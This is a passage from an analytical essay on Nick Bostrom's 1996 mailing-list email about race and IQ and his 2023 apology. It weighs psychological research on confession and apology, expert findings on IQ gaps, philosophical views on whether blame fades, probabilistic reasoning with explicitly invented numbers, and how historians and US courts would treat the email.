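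The Oxford inquiry accepted that Bostrom's January apology was sincere. This counts against the suspicion that he was pretending, but a sincere apology can still leave out the main point. In the extract that Bostrom added to his statement, Oxford also described his "acknowledgement of the distress your actions caused" as genuine. The statement contains no such acknowledgement, so he must have made it elsewhere, probably to the investigators, who would then have been judging a fuller apology than the one the public had read.

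### Whether he was right to publish first

Lawyers call it "stealing thunder" when a person reveals damaging facts about himself before an opponent can. Psychologists have tested whether it works. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, asked 201 Canadian undergraduates to read about Brian, a politician who campaigned against corruption but whose team had accepted money from a prohibited donor. Some students learned this from an oversight committee and others from Brian himself. In some versions Brian also explained why he was confessing (he did not want to betray the public's trust, and thought dishonesty unjust) or described the investigation that had uncovered the donation. The students then rated him from 1 to 9:

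| How students learned of the donation | Trustworthiness | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| The committee revealed it | 3.76 | 4.34 |
| Brian confessed | 4.75 | 4.90 |
| Brian confessed and gave his moral reasons | 5.63 | 5.75 |
| Brian confessed and described the investigation | 5.73 | 5.66 |

The researchers pooled this experiment with five similar ones, totaling 1,573 students. Confessing first still helped, but the effects were small, with correlations of 0.13 for trustworthiness and 0.09 for credibility (0 means no effect and 1 a perfect relationship). Giving a moral reason helped further.

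Bostrom also gave a reason for confessing, but his reason was that he expected someone else to publish the email. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues warn that a reason can also reflect badly on the person confessing, as when someone comes forward because an employee has threatened to expose him. They did not test this case, which is close to Bostrom's. They also cite earlier research in which people found a confession more credible when nobody else was likely to have discovered the offence. Bostrom told his readers at the outset that discovery was likely. One Forum member admired his candour about this, and concealing it would have been less honest. But Bostrom could have admitted that the search had prompted him and added that he should have spoken sooner.

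In *Stealing thunder* (2021), Nguyen and colleagues varied how much detail people gave when they confessed wrongdoing. Across four studies, the most specific confessions worked best, and vaguer ones gave weak and limited protection. This supports Bostrom's decision to reprint the whole email. In *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, Dolnik, Case and Williams found that the tactic worked on mock jurors even when the person did not play down the damaging fact. If readers are like those jurors, Bostrom did not need to begin by telling them how noisy the list was.

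A person can confess without apologising, so whether an apology helps is a separate question. In *Walk the Talk*, Szanton, Kodipady and colleagues (2025) ran three studies with 300 participants in total. In the first, 100 Americans read 16 short stories in which a high-status person showed prejudice. In one story, a famous musician underpaid the only technician of colour on her staff. Depending on the version, she apologised, made reparation by paying the technician a bonus and correcting the wages, did both, or did neither and carried on planning her tour. An apology raised participants' ratings of the response by 0.87 points and reparation raised them by 1.30, effect sizes (d) of 0.65 and 0.97, which are large for psychology. An apology added less when the person had also offered reparation.

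These results suggest that Bostrom was better off apologising than saying nothing, and that an offer of amends might have helped him more than anything else he could have added. But each story had a lower-status victim who could receive an apology or compensation, whereas Bostrom had insulted a whole race. The participants also read about invented people, while many of Bostrom's readers already had strong opinions about him or his movement.

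Apologies have done worse in experiments on real public controversies. In *Does apologizing work?* (2019), about half the respondents read that a public figure had apologised for a controversial remark, and the rest read that he had stood firm. Believing that the politician Rand Paul had apologised for his comments on civil rights did not change whether people would vote for him. Women and liberals who read that the economist Larry Summers had apologised for his comments about women in science and engineering were more likely to say he should have faced consequences. *Should Public Figures Apologize?* (Sunstein, 2020) likewise found that a strategic apology can be futile or counterproductive.

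Summers is the closest match to Bostrom in these experiments, because his remarks also concerned a group's place in intellectual work. But he had not used a slur, and people could reasonably disagree about whether he had anything to apologise for. Almost nobody defended the wording of the 1996 email, so standing firm would probably have gone much worse for Bostrom than it did for Summers.

Publishing first was probably a reasonable decision, though it could not have helped Bostrom much. Many people learned of the email from the press anyway. Vice reported that the apology was on his own website, but also that he had heard someone was looking for embarrassing posts, so its readers saw his confession alongside the least flattering reason for it. He could not have known that Torres meant to mention the email only briefly. He could have published just as early but left out the smear campaigns,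 the genetics and the eugenics, which would have given him room to explain what was wrong with the sentence.

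## The case against judging Bostrom by an old post

Most of Bostrom's defenders also disliked the 1996 email, but they thought it unfair to judge him by it in 2023. Many explained why in *Thread for discussing Bostrom's email and apology*, which the Effective Altruism Forum's moderators set up because the subject was swamping the site. The moderators warned that people had created accounts over the previous week to vote and comment. They added that people who feel strongly about "human biodiversity", a label for the belief that races differ genetically in traits such as intelligence, sometimes vote in groups wherever the subject comes up. The votes are therefore a poor guide to what effective altruists thought of these arguments.

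### Changed standards

When Sandberg posted the link to the 2023 statement, he argued that standards of offensiveness had changed since 1996. They have certainly changed for the slur. In *Thread for discussing Bostrom's email and apology*, a commenter named Brian recalled studying *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* at an American high school in 2005. The class said the slur when discussing the character Jim, because Mark Twain had used it, and this caused no problems. People then were more willing to distinguish mentioning a slur from using it, and Bostrom had only mentioned it. He could reasonably have expected less outrage in 1996 than a student would expect today. But Brian's class was repeating a word from a famous novel, while Bostrom put the word in a sentence he had made up.

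The argument is weaker for the sentence about intelligence. *Subjective vs. normative offensiveness*, a short online essay, distinguishes two meanings of "offensive". A remark can make someone feel offended, or it can deserve moral criticism. If Alex tells Billy, a devoted Mets fan, that the team's pitcher played badly, Billy may take offence, but Alex has done nothing wrong. A change in standards affects how many people feel offended, but it excuses the speaker from criticism only if he could not have been expected to see at the time what was wrong with the remark.

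Bostrom can't easily claim that excuse, because he predicted the offence in the email. Two years earlier, *The Bell Curve* had started a furious public argument about race and IQ, so an educated person in 1996 had good reason to know the subject was inflammatory. Members of the list objected to the sentence within days, and one of them warned that such talk could damage the movement.

But they were mild about it, and on a similar list today somebody would almost certainly call the email racist. Sandberg was therefore right that the same email would have been received differently in 2023. This helps explain why Bostrom felt free to send it, but it does little to show that he was right to, since black people had as much reason to resent the sentence in 1996 as they do now.

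### Youth

Brian also argued that Bostrom, at 23, was "essentially still a kid" when he wrote the email. Bostrom was not spreading racist views in 2023, so punishing him would not stop any continuing harm and could only deter others from writing such things. Brian saw some benefit in that, but worried about young people growing up knowing that anything foolish they had ever written online could count against them for life. He did not claim to know the right balance.

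Another commenter, Jason, accepted that Bostrom's age and the 26 years that had passed were both mitigating, but thought that "still a kid" went too far. He argued that if 23-year-olds are children, nobody should give them a job in which they could do serious harm. Brian largely accepted this and said that few people of that age should run a major organisation. A 23-year-old commenter similarly objected that anyone who gives young adults credit for their achievements should also hold them responsible for their mistakes, and pointed out that many mental abilities peak at around that age.

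Brian replied that he had meant wisdom, not intelligence. He thought that people learn what is hurtful largely by seeing others get into trouble, and that a student absorbed in mathematics or science may learn it late. He cited as evidence Bostrom's remark that he had only "recently" begun to doubt that blunt talk would work with most people, a doubt most people would have found too obvious to mention. Someone then pointed out that Bostrom had nevertheless described the taboo accurately in the same email.

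Bostrom knew that the sentence would offend people, but he seems not to have understood why, and he treated their reaction as a misunderstanding of what he meant. Clever young men often make this error, so it is fair to blame him less than a man of 50 who wrote the same thing. But this excuses the first message better than the later ones, which he wrote after others had explained the problem to him.

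Bostrom's record since the email is a stronger defense than his age when he wrote it. Even Torres quoted no later work in which he repeated the sentence. Someone who writes one such email at 23 and nothing like it for the next 26 years has a better claim to leniency than someone who keeps writing them.

### What experts believed about race and IQ

A third defence is that Bostrom was repeating what psychologists had found. One commenter in *Thread for discussing Bostrom's email and apology* called the existence of a racial IQ gap "as ironclad and universally accepted" as it had been in 1996. People on both sides often ran together three different claims:

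1. Black people have lower average scores on IQ tests.
2. People with lower scores are more stupid.
3. The difference in average scores has a genetic cause.

Bostrom made the first two claims in the email. He did not make the third.

The best evidence of expert opinion at the time is a report by a task force of eleven experts, which the American Psychological Association appointed after the argument over *The Bell Curve*. The report came out in February 1996, six months before the email. The task force found that black Americans had long averaged about 15 points, or roughly one standard deviation, below white Americans on IQ tests. The gap may have been closing, since several studies of children after 1980 had put it below ten points. The task force did not think that obvious flaws in the tests explained the gap, or that differences in income and education alone did.

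On the first claim, the defenders are right about the United States, but Bostrom's claim went well beyond the evidence they cite for it. He compared black people with "mankind in general", and most black people do not live in the United States. The task force gave no average for black people worldwide or for humanity, and it warned against expecting precision from comparisons between cultures. Even for Japan, a rich country with good schools, one researcher had estimated an average IQ of 111 and another had estimated between 101 and 105.

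The second claim has less support. IQ scores predict some things people associate with intelligence. The task force put their correlation with school grades at about 0.5, so differences in scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in grades. But the tests do not measure creativity, wisdom, practical sense or sensitivity to other people, which people also have in mind when they call someone clever or stupid.

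Average scores can be an especially poor guide to what a group achieves. The task force cited research in which Chinese Americans had an average IQ slightly below 100. In the 1980 census, 55% of employed Chinese Americans had managerial, professional or technical jobs, compared with 34% of white Americans. Test scores alone would have predicted that level of success only for a white group with an average IQ of almost 120.

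With the second claim, Bostrom also moved from a statistic to an insult. The task force stressed that scores vary much more within each group than between group averages, so a great many black people score higher than a great many white people. The sentence leaves this out. One commenter thought the 2023 apology was a genuine attempt but still criticised Bostrom for not taking back his remark that he liked the sentence, which the commenter called ambiguous and, on one reading, obviously false.

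On the third claim, the task force reported that there was "certainly no such support for a genetic interpretation". It cited a study of children whose fathers were American soldiers stationed in Germany after the Second World War. The children of black and white fathers had the same average score. Other researchers had used blood groups to estimate black Americans' degree of African ancestry, and found no significant correlation with their IQ scores. Average scores in many countries had also risen by more than 15 points in about 50 years. Genes do not change that quickly, so changes in people's surroundings can evidently produce a difference as large as the one between black and white Americans.

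The task force did not claim to know the cause. It thought explanations based on discrimination and culture might be right, but had little direct evidence for them either. Some experts disagreed with it about genes. In December 1994 a group of researchers had published a statement in *The Wall Street Journal* defending *The Bell Curve*, including the suggestion that the gap might be partly genetic. A person who believed this in 1996 could have cited some professors who agreed, but not the profession's own review.

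The case against a genetic explanation has since become stronger. The scientific consensus in the 2020s is that the gaps between racial groups come from people's environments, not their genes. In 2023 the US National Academies advised geneticists not to use race as a stand-in for genetic variation, because racial categories are social and match human genetic differences poorly. One commenter in the thread objected that, in surveys, most intelligence researchers attribute some of the gap to genes, but conceded that these surveys "have their problems". Such surveys also measure researchers' beliefs rather than the cause of the gap.

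Some critics thought Bostrom had implied the third claim. One argued that when people hear that a group "has" a lower IQ, they usually take it to mean that its members were born that way. Many readers probably did take it that way, which is a good reason to avoid the phrase but much weaker evidence that Bostrom meant it in that sense.

Expert opinion is therefore a defense of only part of the email. A psychologist in 1996 could have agreed that there was a gap in American test scores and still thought the sentence was a careless and insulting way to describe it.

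### Open inquiry

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor who describes himself as having Asperger's, a form of autism, worried less about Bostrom than about others who might say the wrong thing. He wrote in *Thread for discussing Bostrom's email and apology* that effective altruism had been an "oasis" for people who are good at "decoupling", which means judging whether a statement is true apart from its associations. Such people often offend others unintentionally, and Miller argued that punishing them for it would drive out the kind of people who had created the movement. He said he had seen this happen dozens of times in universities. He did not claim that Bostrom was autistic.

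A commenter called AnonymousQualy agreed that the movement should forgive people who break social rules by accident, but said the email showed that Bostrom knew exactly which taboo he was breaking. An autistic commenter made the same point, and added that free discussion of race and IQ made him feel "sick, and anxious" rather than welcome, and left him worried that he was associating with bad people.

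Miller answered that taboos differ between countries. When he taught at a Chinese university, his students wanted to discuss race and intelligence much more than he was comfortable with. This is a good reason to be patient with a newcomer from another culture. It does not excuse Bostrom, who had described the Western taboo correctly. It also gives little support to the general argument, because someone who breaks a rule unknowingly needs to have the rule explained more than they need to be exempted from it.

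The argument is more persuasive without the appeal to autism. If people see a famous colleague condemned for an old message, they may hide their own views, and nobody can find out what they think or correct them. One critic of Bostrom unintentionally gave the defenders some evidence for this by writing that he "should have lied about his views". The critic compared him to an atheist who wants to help women in a conservative part of Afghanistan and would do better to pretend to be a Muslim. If prominent people followed this advice, their statements about race would reassure nobody, because readers would expect them to write the same thing whatever they believed.

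Brian worried that when scientists seem to be suppressing a subject, outsiders become more curious about it and suspect that there is a secret to find. He preferred to treat the question of a genetic gap as uninteresting, partly because so little would follow from the answer. Another commenter asked defenders what use a more accurate belief about racial averages would be, given that "one never interacts with a distribution". For example, an employer who has read an applicant's work doesn't need to guess its quality from the average score of a group.

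Some defenders feared the taboo would spread to more useful subjects. A Forum member who thought Bostrom had nothing to apologise for gave the example of using genetics to raise intelligence. But Bostrom had published work on choosing embryos for intelligence nine years before the scandal, and had kept his job and his reputation. This suggests that people could discuss even a subject close to the taboo if they were careful.

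The effect on black readers also mattered. Chris, a black reader who had believed in effective altruism, found it "quite frightening" that a leader of a movement with billions of dollars to spend on shaping the future seemed to think black people inherently inferior. Chris was trying to persuade other black people to overlook the movement's lack of diversity, and the affair made this harder. Several people replied that Bostrom had never claimed a genetic cause. They were right, but Chris could not know what Bostrom did believe, because Bostrom had not said so in 2023 either.

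A commenter named Nathan tried to explain such reactions to people who did not share them. He described two friends in a taxi whose driver takes a corner too fast. One asks the driver to slow down, and the other keeps saying it's fine. By then, Nathan wrote, the speed matters less than whether one friend will support the other when she feels unsafe. The comparison explains why long arguments about IQ statistics upset people who wanted some acknowledgement first. It is less useful for deciding what should happen to Bostrom, because the driver gives up almost nothing by slowing down.

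Another commenter had promoted human biodiversity in 2015 and 2016 and now considered this one of the biggest regrets of her life. She had watched friends who seemed kind and reasonable take up the idea and move to the far right. One person's experience can't show that the idea caused the change, because people already moving to the right may have found it attractive. But her experience is a reason to doubt that open discussion always leads people towards better views.

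Some of Bostrom's critics were afraid, and so was at least one defender. This commenter, who was building a whole life around effective altruism, compared the reaction to seeing one's neighbours join a mob. The commenter and Chris were both thinking of leaving the movement or caring less about it, so probably no policy would have kept everyone.

The argument from open inquiry is much stronger against official penalties, such as the University of Oxford's decision to suspend Bostrom for months while it investigated, than against mere criticism. His critics were taking part in the open discussion that his defenders wanted to protect, and a rule against criticising the email would also have made people hide what they thought.

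### Whether blame fades

Philosophers have asked more generally whether a person can stop deserving blame. Matheson (2024), in *Blameworthiness is Terminable*, separates what makes people blameworthy when they act from what makes them blameworthy afterwards. Bostrom's youth and the standards of 1996 affect only how blameworthy he was when he sent the email. If he understood less at 23 than he would have at 40, he deserved less blame from the start. The 26 years that passed before the dispute raise the separate question of whether he still deserved blame in 2023.

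Khoury and Matheson argue in *Is Blameworthiness Forever?* that blameworthiness can diminish. Their opponents picture a ledger of each person's life, written in permanent ink. Khoury and Matheson think this picture gains some of its appeal from a confusion. Because nobody can change the past, it will always be true that a wrongdoer deserved blame at the time, but it does not follow that he will always deserve it. Similarly, it will always be true that a champion swimmer was fast at 20, but she may be slow at 70.

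To find out what the permanent view requires, they imagine identical twins, Barry and Larry. Barry robs a liquor store and kills its owner, then convinces the police that Larry did it. Larry does not deserve the blame, because he is not the man who committed the crime. Barry seems to still deserve it because he is that man. On the permanent view, being the same person is enough to keep someone fully blameworthy for as long as he lives.

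Khoury and Matheson answer that being the same person requires very little. According to one leading theory, a person is a living organism and would survive even in a permanent vegetative state. According to another, a person survives through overlapping psychological links. A man of 49 shares most of his memories, beliefs and intentions with himself at 48, who shared most of his with himself at 47, and so on back to 23. Each link can be strong even if almost nothing distinctive about the young man remains at 49. If identity were enough for blame, a man could deserve full blame for an act even if he no longer had any of the attitudes behind it. Khoury and Matheson find this implausible, and conclude that blame depends partly on what the person is like now.

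In their view, Bostrom deserves less blame only to the extent that he has lost whatever led him to write the email, such as his pleasure in repugnant wording and his indifference to how black people would take it, however much time has passed. There is some evidence that he has changed. In 2023 he still thought that provocative styles of communication "have a place", but added "not like this!", and the Oxford inquiry noted that he had begun educating himself. However, he never explained what was wrong with the sentence, so the public has little basis for judging how much he has changed.

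In *Still Guilty*, Randolph Clarke, a philosopher at Florida State University, defends the permanent view, which holds that someone who is once blameworthy for an act is always blameworthy for it, even if he no longer has any of the relevant states of mind. Clarke considers the objection that blameworthiness ends when a person has felt enough remorse, suffered enough punishment or received forgiveness. He accepts several of the points behind this objection but thinks they are compatible with his view. For instance, remorse might give other people a good reason to stop blaming someone who is still blameworthy.

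If Clarke is right, Bostrom will still be blameworthy for the email when he is 90, however much he has changed. But people could still forgive him, work with him and stop bringing it up. Khoury and Matheson could recommend the same treatment for a reformed Bostrom, but they would think he had become less blameworthy. Clarke would think he was as blameworthy as ever but that people had good reasons to let the matter rest.

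Repentance matters on both views, but it matters more on the first. Forgiveness has puzzled philosophers because only blameworthy people need it, yet they seem to deserve blame. Some answer that repentance makes forgiveness appropriate. Others object that a blameworthy person remains blameworthy however much he repents. Khoury, in *Forgiveness, Repentance, and Diachronic Blameworthiness*, replies that this objection rests on a mistaken assumption, evidently that blameworthiness never fades. If it does fade as people change, someone who repents may be changing what made him blameworthy.

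Hadi Fazeli defends a third position in a doctoral dissertation. He argues that wrongdoers become less blameworthy as they receive the harm they deserve, and can stop being blameworthy altogether. If they never receive it, they remain blameworthy even after death. On this account, Bostrom did not become less blameworthy during the 26 years in which hardly anyone remembered the email. The months of suspension and public condemnation in 2023 would have made him less blameworthy, though people who accept Fazeli's theory could still disagree about how much harm a single email deserved.

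## How much one old message shows about what its author thinks

If Khoury and Matheson are right, how much blame Bostrom deserved in 2023 depended partly on what he was like by then. Most of the people judging him had never met him, and they relied heavily on an email he had sent at 23. They often ran together four questions:

1. Did he write it?
2. Did he mean it?
3. Did he still think it in 2023?
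4. Did it shape his work?

Bostrom certainly wrote it, as he admitted in 2023.

Bostrom almost certainly meant what he wrote. In the 1996 email he said he thought the sentence was true and explained what he took it to mean, and he defended it for another week. The best reason for doubt is his remark that he liked repugnant formulations, since someone who likes them may write things partly for effect. But he added that they had to be correct, so even someone who thinks he was showing off should accept that he believed something. He probably believed the explanation, which was about average IQ, and chose the word "stupid" because it was provocative.

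It is much harder to tell whether Bostrom still believed in 2023 what he wrote in 1996. The evidence is what he has published since the email, what he left out of his 2023 statement, and research on how long people keep their opinions.

Whether the belief shaped his work is a separate question, because a person can hold an ugly opinion all his life without using it in anything he publishes. Good evidence that it did would be an argument that needs the claim about race as a premise, or a draft or letter in which Bostrom connected that claim to his work. His later papers contain little evidence of this kind. He published "Existential Risks" in 2002, so the relevant views for that paper are the ones he held then. If he changed his mind in 2010, he did not hold the belief in 2023, but he could still have used it in earlier work.

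### How long people keep their opinions

Sociologists study how people's attitudes change by using panel surveys, which ask the same people the same questions year after year. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues analysed 609 questions from seven such surveys in five countries in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*. They found that adults often change their attitudes, but usually not by much. In the United States, college graduates changed less than other people.

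*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) gives more support to the idea that adults change. Its author, Lersch, used surveys that ran for up to 36 years and found lasting change on 297 of 428 questions. But the changes were small. Edelmann and colleagues put the average at about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. At that rate, people would move by less than a fifth of a standard deviation over 26 years, and most would still be near where they started.

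These findings make it more likely that Bostrom kept his opinion. However, an earlier study by Kiley and Vaisey found more lasting change among people aged 18 to 30, and Bostrom was 23. The average change can also be small even if a few people changed their minds completely. And many of the survey questions concern values, whereas Bostrom had made a factual claim and written that he might be wrong about it, and a person can drop a claim like that after reading one good book.

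### Use and mention

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) illustrates this with the name Jim. Someone who says that Jim went to Paris is using the name to talk about a man, while someone who says that "Jim" has three letters is mentioning the name to talk about the word itself.

Bostrom mentioned the slur only as part of what he thought other people would hear, so its appearance in the email is not evidence that he hated black people.

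Bostrom asserted the sentence about intelligence, because he wrote after it that he thought it was true. Anyone who says that the sentence "Snow is white" is true is committed to snow being white in the same way. A defender might argue that he only mentioned this sentence too, since he also introduced it as an example and set it on a line of its own, but he asserted it as plainly as if he had written it without any introduction.

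The distinction is a reply to people who thought Bostrom had called black people by the slur or declared that he hated them. It doesn't excuse the sentence, which is much better evidence of what he believed than the slur is.

Mentioning a slur can also hurt people. Lepore (2024), in *Inflammatory Language*, argues that slurs can offend even inside quotation marks. When *The New York Times* published an essay on the history of the slur in Bostrom's email, the editors added a warning because the essay spelled it out. Lepore attributes the offence to the word's usual sound or spelling, not its meaning. This would explain why a similar-sounding Mandarin word for "that" has caused trouble in a language class, and why replacing some letters with asterisks makes a slur less offensive. Antony (2025), in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, replies that people take offence because they recognise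 a particular word. On either account, a reader who understood that Bostrom was only mentioning the slur could still find it painful to read.

Lepore does not say whether the speaker is to blame for this. It seems reasonable to ask whether the speaker needed the word. *How quotation and referential intentions modulate the derogatory force of slur utterances* (2024) describes a black security guard at a school in Wisconsin who lost his job for telling a student not to call him the slur. The guard was repeating an insult to object to it, whereas Bostrom made up his line and did not need the slur to make his point.

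### An example with invented numbers

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. American courts define relevance similarly. Under Rule 401 in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 fails this test because it is equally probable whether the claim is true or false.

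All the numbers in this example are invented. They show how the reasoning works, not how likely it is that Bostrom held any view.

Suppose that a reader who has not yet seen the email thinks there is a 10% chance that an author like Bostrom believes today that black people are on average less intelligent than white people. In odds, that is 1 to 9. Suppose also that someone who believes this today is four times as likely to have written such an email in 1996 as someone who does not. The reader multiplies the odds by the ratio:

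1/9 × 4 = 4/9

Odds of 4 to 9 are a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. The email has roughly tripled the probability, but it remains below half, so the author probably does not hold the view today.

The ratio is only 4, even though the message is frank, because people can change their minds in 26 years. The ratio for whether the author held the view in 1996 might be 100, which would raise the probability from 10% to about 92%. A reader who thinks adults change little might choose a higher ratio for the present day, such as 10, which would make the probability 53%.

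The reader can then add the later evidence:

| Evidence | Invented ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| The 1996 email | 4 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| He did not repeat the sentence for 26 years | 2/3 | 8 to 27 | 23% |
| He wrote about IQ and falling fertility | 3/2 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| He rejected "racialist" assumptions in print | 3/4 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
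| The 2023 statement, as a suspicious reader sees it | 2 | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| The 2023 statement, as a trusting reader sees it | 1/2 | 1 to 6 | 14% |

The last two rows are alternatives, and each starts from the 25% above them.

Later silence only slightly lowers the probability that the author held the view, because someone who held it would know that repeating it could end his career. The ratio of 2/3 assumes that two-thirds of people who held the view would have kept quiet, and that almost everyone who didn't hold it would have written nothing like it. Silence is stronger evidence when people have searched hard for another such statement, as Bostrom's critics did in 2023.

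The later texts contain evidence both for and against the view that he believed the email's claim. Someone who believed it would be somewhat more likely to worry in print that clever people were having fewer children, and somewhat less likely to condemn the racial assumptions of the old eugenicists. A reader who finds the fertility passages racial only because of the email should give those passages a likelihood ratio close to 1.

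The 2023 statement makes the largest difference, and it could reasonably move readers either way. Bostrom wrote that he rejected the email utterly, but he did not say that the claim about intelligence was false. Someone who had given up the view would be more likely to do both. Readers should choose a ratio above 1 if they find the omission more telling, and below 1 if they find the rejection more telling. If he had written plainly that the claim was false, the ratio might have been 1/5, and the probability would have dropped from 25% to about 6%, but not to zero, because a believer could have lied.

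The chance that the belief shaped a particular paper is the product of two probabilities. If there were a 60% chance that Bostrom still held the view in 2002, and a 10% chance that it would have influenced "Existential Risks" if he did, the chance that it influenced the paper would be 6%. So someone can be fairly confident that he held the view when he wrote the paper and still doubt that it affected what he wrote.

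### What a search of a large archive will find

Bostrom's 1996 email became famous because it was offensive, so it is not a random sample of his messages. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the examples people see were picked for being extreme.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that any post to a mailing list has a 1 in 500 chance of containing a line that would badly damage its author decades later. If someone writes 400 posts, the chance that all of them are harmless is (499/500)^400, or about 45%. That leaves about a 55% chance that at least one contains a damaging line, even though almost all posts are harmless.

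A large mailing list is almost certain to contain some damning messages. The searchable copy of the Extropians list has about 130,000 messages. If 1 in 500 were damning, there would be about 260. Even at 1 in 10,000, there would be about 13, enough for a long and shocking article. Quoting ten dreadful posts therefore shows very little about how common such posts were, because a determined search would find ten even on a fairly decent list.

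To find out what the list was usually like, someone would have to read a random sample of about 1,000 messages and count the offensive ones. Doing the same for another 1990s mailing list would help, since people may have written more crudely everywhere then than they do now. Even a good sample would represent the list's posts rather than its subscribers, because a few people might have written most of the offensive messages, and many subscribers hardly wrote at all.

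The selection effect is much less of a problem for conclusions about what one man wrote. Bostrom asserted the sentence regardless of whether anyone later went looking for it. However, the effect does matter when judging whether the email was typical of him.

When someone searches a person's record for a damning post, finding one reveals less about the rest of the record the longer that record is. Suppose a careful author writes something damning in 1 post out of 5,000, and a reckless author in 1 out of 100. If a post drawn at random is damning, it is 50 times as likely to have come from the reckless author. But if someone searches 400 posts and reports only that at least one was damning, the ratio drops to about 13, because the search would find such a post for about 98% of reckless authors and 8% of careful ones. With 4,000 posts, it would find one for 55% of careful authors, and the ratio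 would be less than 2.

The number of posts Bostrom sent is unknown, but he described himself as an occasional contributor over a few years. That suggests a fairly short record, which makes the email somewhat more informative about him. He also wrote that he was publishing "the very worst of the worst" of his posts. If that is true, everything else he sent was milder. Readers have only his word for this, but his posts are in a public archive that a critic was searching at the time, so he would have been foolish to make the claim if he knew of something worse.

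### How a historian would read the email

Historians call the testing of documents source criticism. They check whether a document is genuine, who wrote it and when, and how the surviving copy was made. They also ask what the writer could have known, whom he was writing to and what he stood to gain. They usually prefer a record made at the time to a recollection written years later, especially if the writer has since acquired a reason to remember things differently.

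By these standards, the email is much better evidence of what Bostrom thought in 1996 than the 2023 statement is. He wrote the email during the discussion, for readers he expected to agree with him, and the statement 26 years later, when he was expecting an attack. He claimed in the statement that the email did not represent his views "then or now". A historian would therefore be sceptical about "then" unless another message from 1996 supported it. The statement is the better source for his views in 2023, despite his motive, because a 1996 email could not record them. The email is worthless as a source on race and intelligence, because Bostrom was a student passing on what he had read somewhere.

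Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, argues in *Interpretation and the understanding of speech acts* that readers have not understood a text until they know what the writer was doing in writing it. He gives the example of a policeman who tells a skater, "The ice over there is very thin." A listener may understand every word and still miss that the policeman is warning the skater.

A writer sometimes means nearly the opposite of what he says. Daniel Defoe wrote *The Shortest-Way with the Dissenters* to ridicule people who wanted to persecute religious dissenters, but the text clearly recommends suppressing the dissenters and preferably executing them.

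Skinner works out what a writer was doing by finding the argument the text belonged to, since the text alone gives only one side of it. Bostrom was answering Musick's defence of giving offence, and he needed an example of a remark that was offensive but, in his view, true. He was giving advice about publicity, and probably also showing Musick that he was not squeamish. He was not proposing a policy or trying to start a discussion about black people, though a reader who has seen only the example might think so.

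But a person can give advice and assert something at the same time. Bostrom might instead have been writing ironically, like Defoe. Skinner suggests testing a theory about a writer's intention by asking whether the writer had the beliefs it requires, whether he had a motive, and whether his other statements fit. Bostrom's other statements do not fit the theory that he was being ironic. When people objected, he explained why he liked the wording, whereas an ironist would probably have explained the joke.

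Skinner also points out that people often do more with their words than they intend. Someone who only means to warn a friend may also be informing him of something. Bostrom's denial that he disliked black people is evidence about what he intended, but the sentence could have insulted them even if he didn't mean it to.

Critics such as the philosopher Martin Hollis have objected that Skinner's method can show what a text amounts to without proving that its author meant it. Skinner replies that it is best to start by assuming that writers meant to do what they did, and that historians can then test this assumption against the writers' beliefs and motives. The objection is serious for the later papers. Torres can show that Bostrom's passage on "dysgenic" pressures repeated an old eugenic worry, but needs further evidence to show that Bostrom was knowingly carrying on the eugenicists' project.

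In an earlier essay, *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969), Skinner warned that researchers' expectations can turn history into mythology, and that researchers forget people's thinking may be inconsistent. A reader who expects a single doctrine in everything Bostrom wrote from 1996 to 2023 will be tempted to make each text fit. It is still fair to look for the view in his later work, because Skinner does expect a person's beliefs to be consistent to some extent. But the reader should be ready to find that they are not.

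### What an American court would do with it

Courts have to decide what an old document proves without letting it mislead a jury. Several of the American Federal Rules of Evidence, though written for trials, address problems that also came up in the dispute over Bostrom's email.

Under Rule 901, a person who offers a document must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is genuine. A document that is at least 20 years old meets this test if it was in a place where a genuine one would probably be and its condition raises no suspicion. The email was 26 years old in 2023 and was in the list's archive, but its sender's name is missing and its date is doubtful, which might raise some suspicion. A lawyer would do better to rely on the signature, the quotations in other people's replies and Bostrom's admission.

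Authentication may become harder as forgeries improve. According to U.S. Courts' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026), the committee responsible for the evidence rules has drafted, but not approved, a rule on deepfakes, which are convincing fakes made with AI. Anyone who challenged an item as a deepfake would first have to produce evidence that it was one. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The rule would matter more for recordings than for plain-text emails, which were already easy to fake in 1996.

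A genuine document may still be hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. Courts generally exclude hearsay because nobody can cross-examine the writer. They long made an exception for "ancient documents", meaning authentic documents at least 20 years old. Lawyers seldom needed the exception, and the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, cites a count of fewer than 100 reported cases in which courts had used it to admit documents.

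By 2015 the first wave of emails and web pages was about to turn 20. The committee feared that lawyers would use the exception to bring in huge quantities of unreliable electronic material, since they did not have to show that an ancient document was reliable. It first proposed abolishing the exception, then compromised by keeping it only for documents prepared before 1 January 1998. The change took effect in December 2017. In a note to U.S. Courts' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, the committee admitted that the date was somewhat arbitrary. It had considered keeping the exception for paper documents of any date, but rejected this because people print out electronic records and scan paper ones.

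The 1996 email was sent 16 months before the cut-off. The archive's web page of it dates from 2002, but this would not disqualify the email. The committee explained that the exception depends on when someone recorded the statement, so a scan of a 1995 letter still dates from 1995. Only text added or changed after the cut-off would fall outside the exception. Most of the list's surviving messages are from 1998 or later and would not qualify.

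In a lawsuit against Bostrom, however, his opponent would not need the exception, because under the rules a party's own statement is not hearsay when the other side offers it against him. The exception would be more useful for other people's messages, such as More's message telling subscribers that the list was no longer private.

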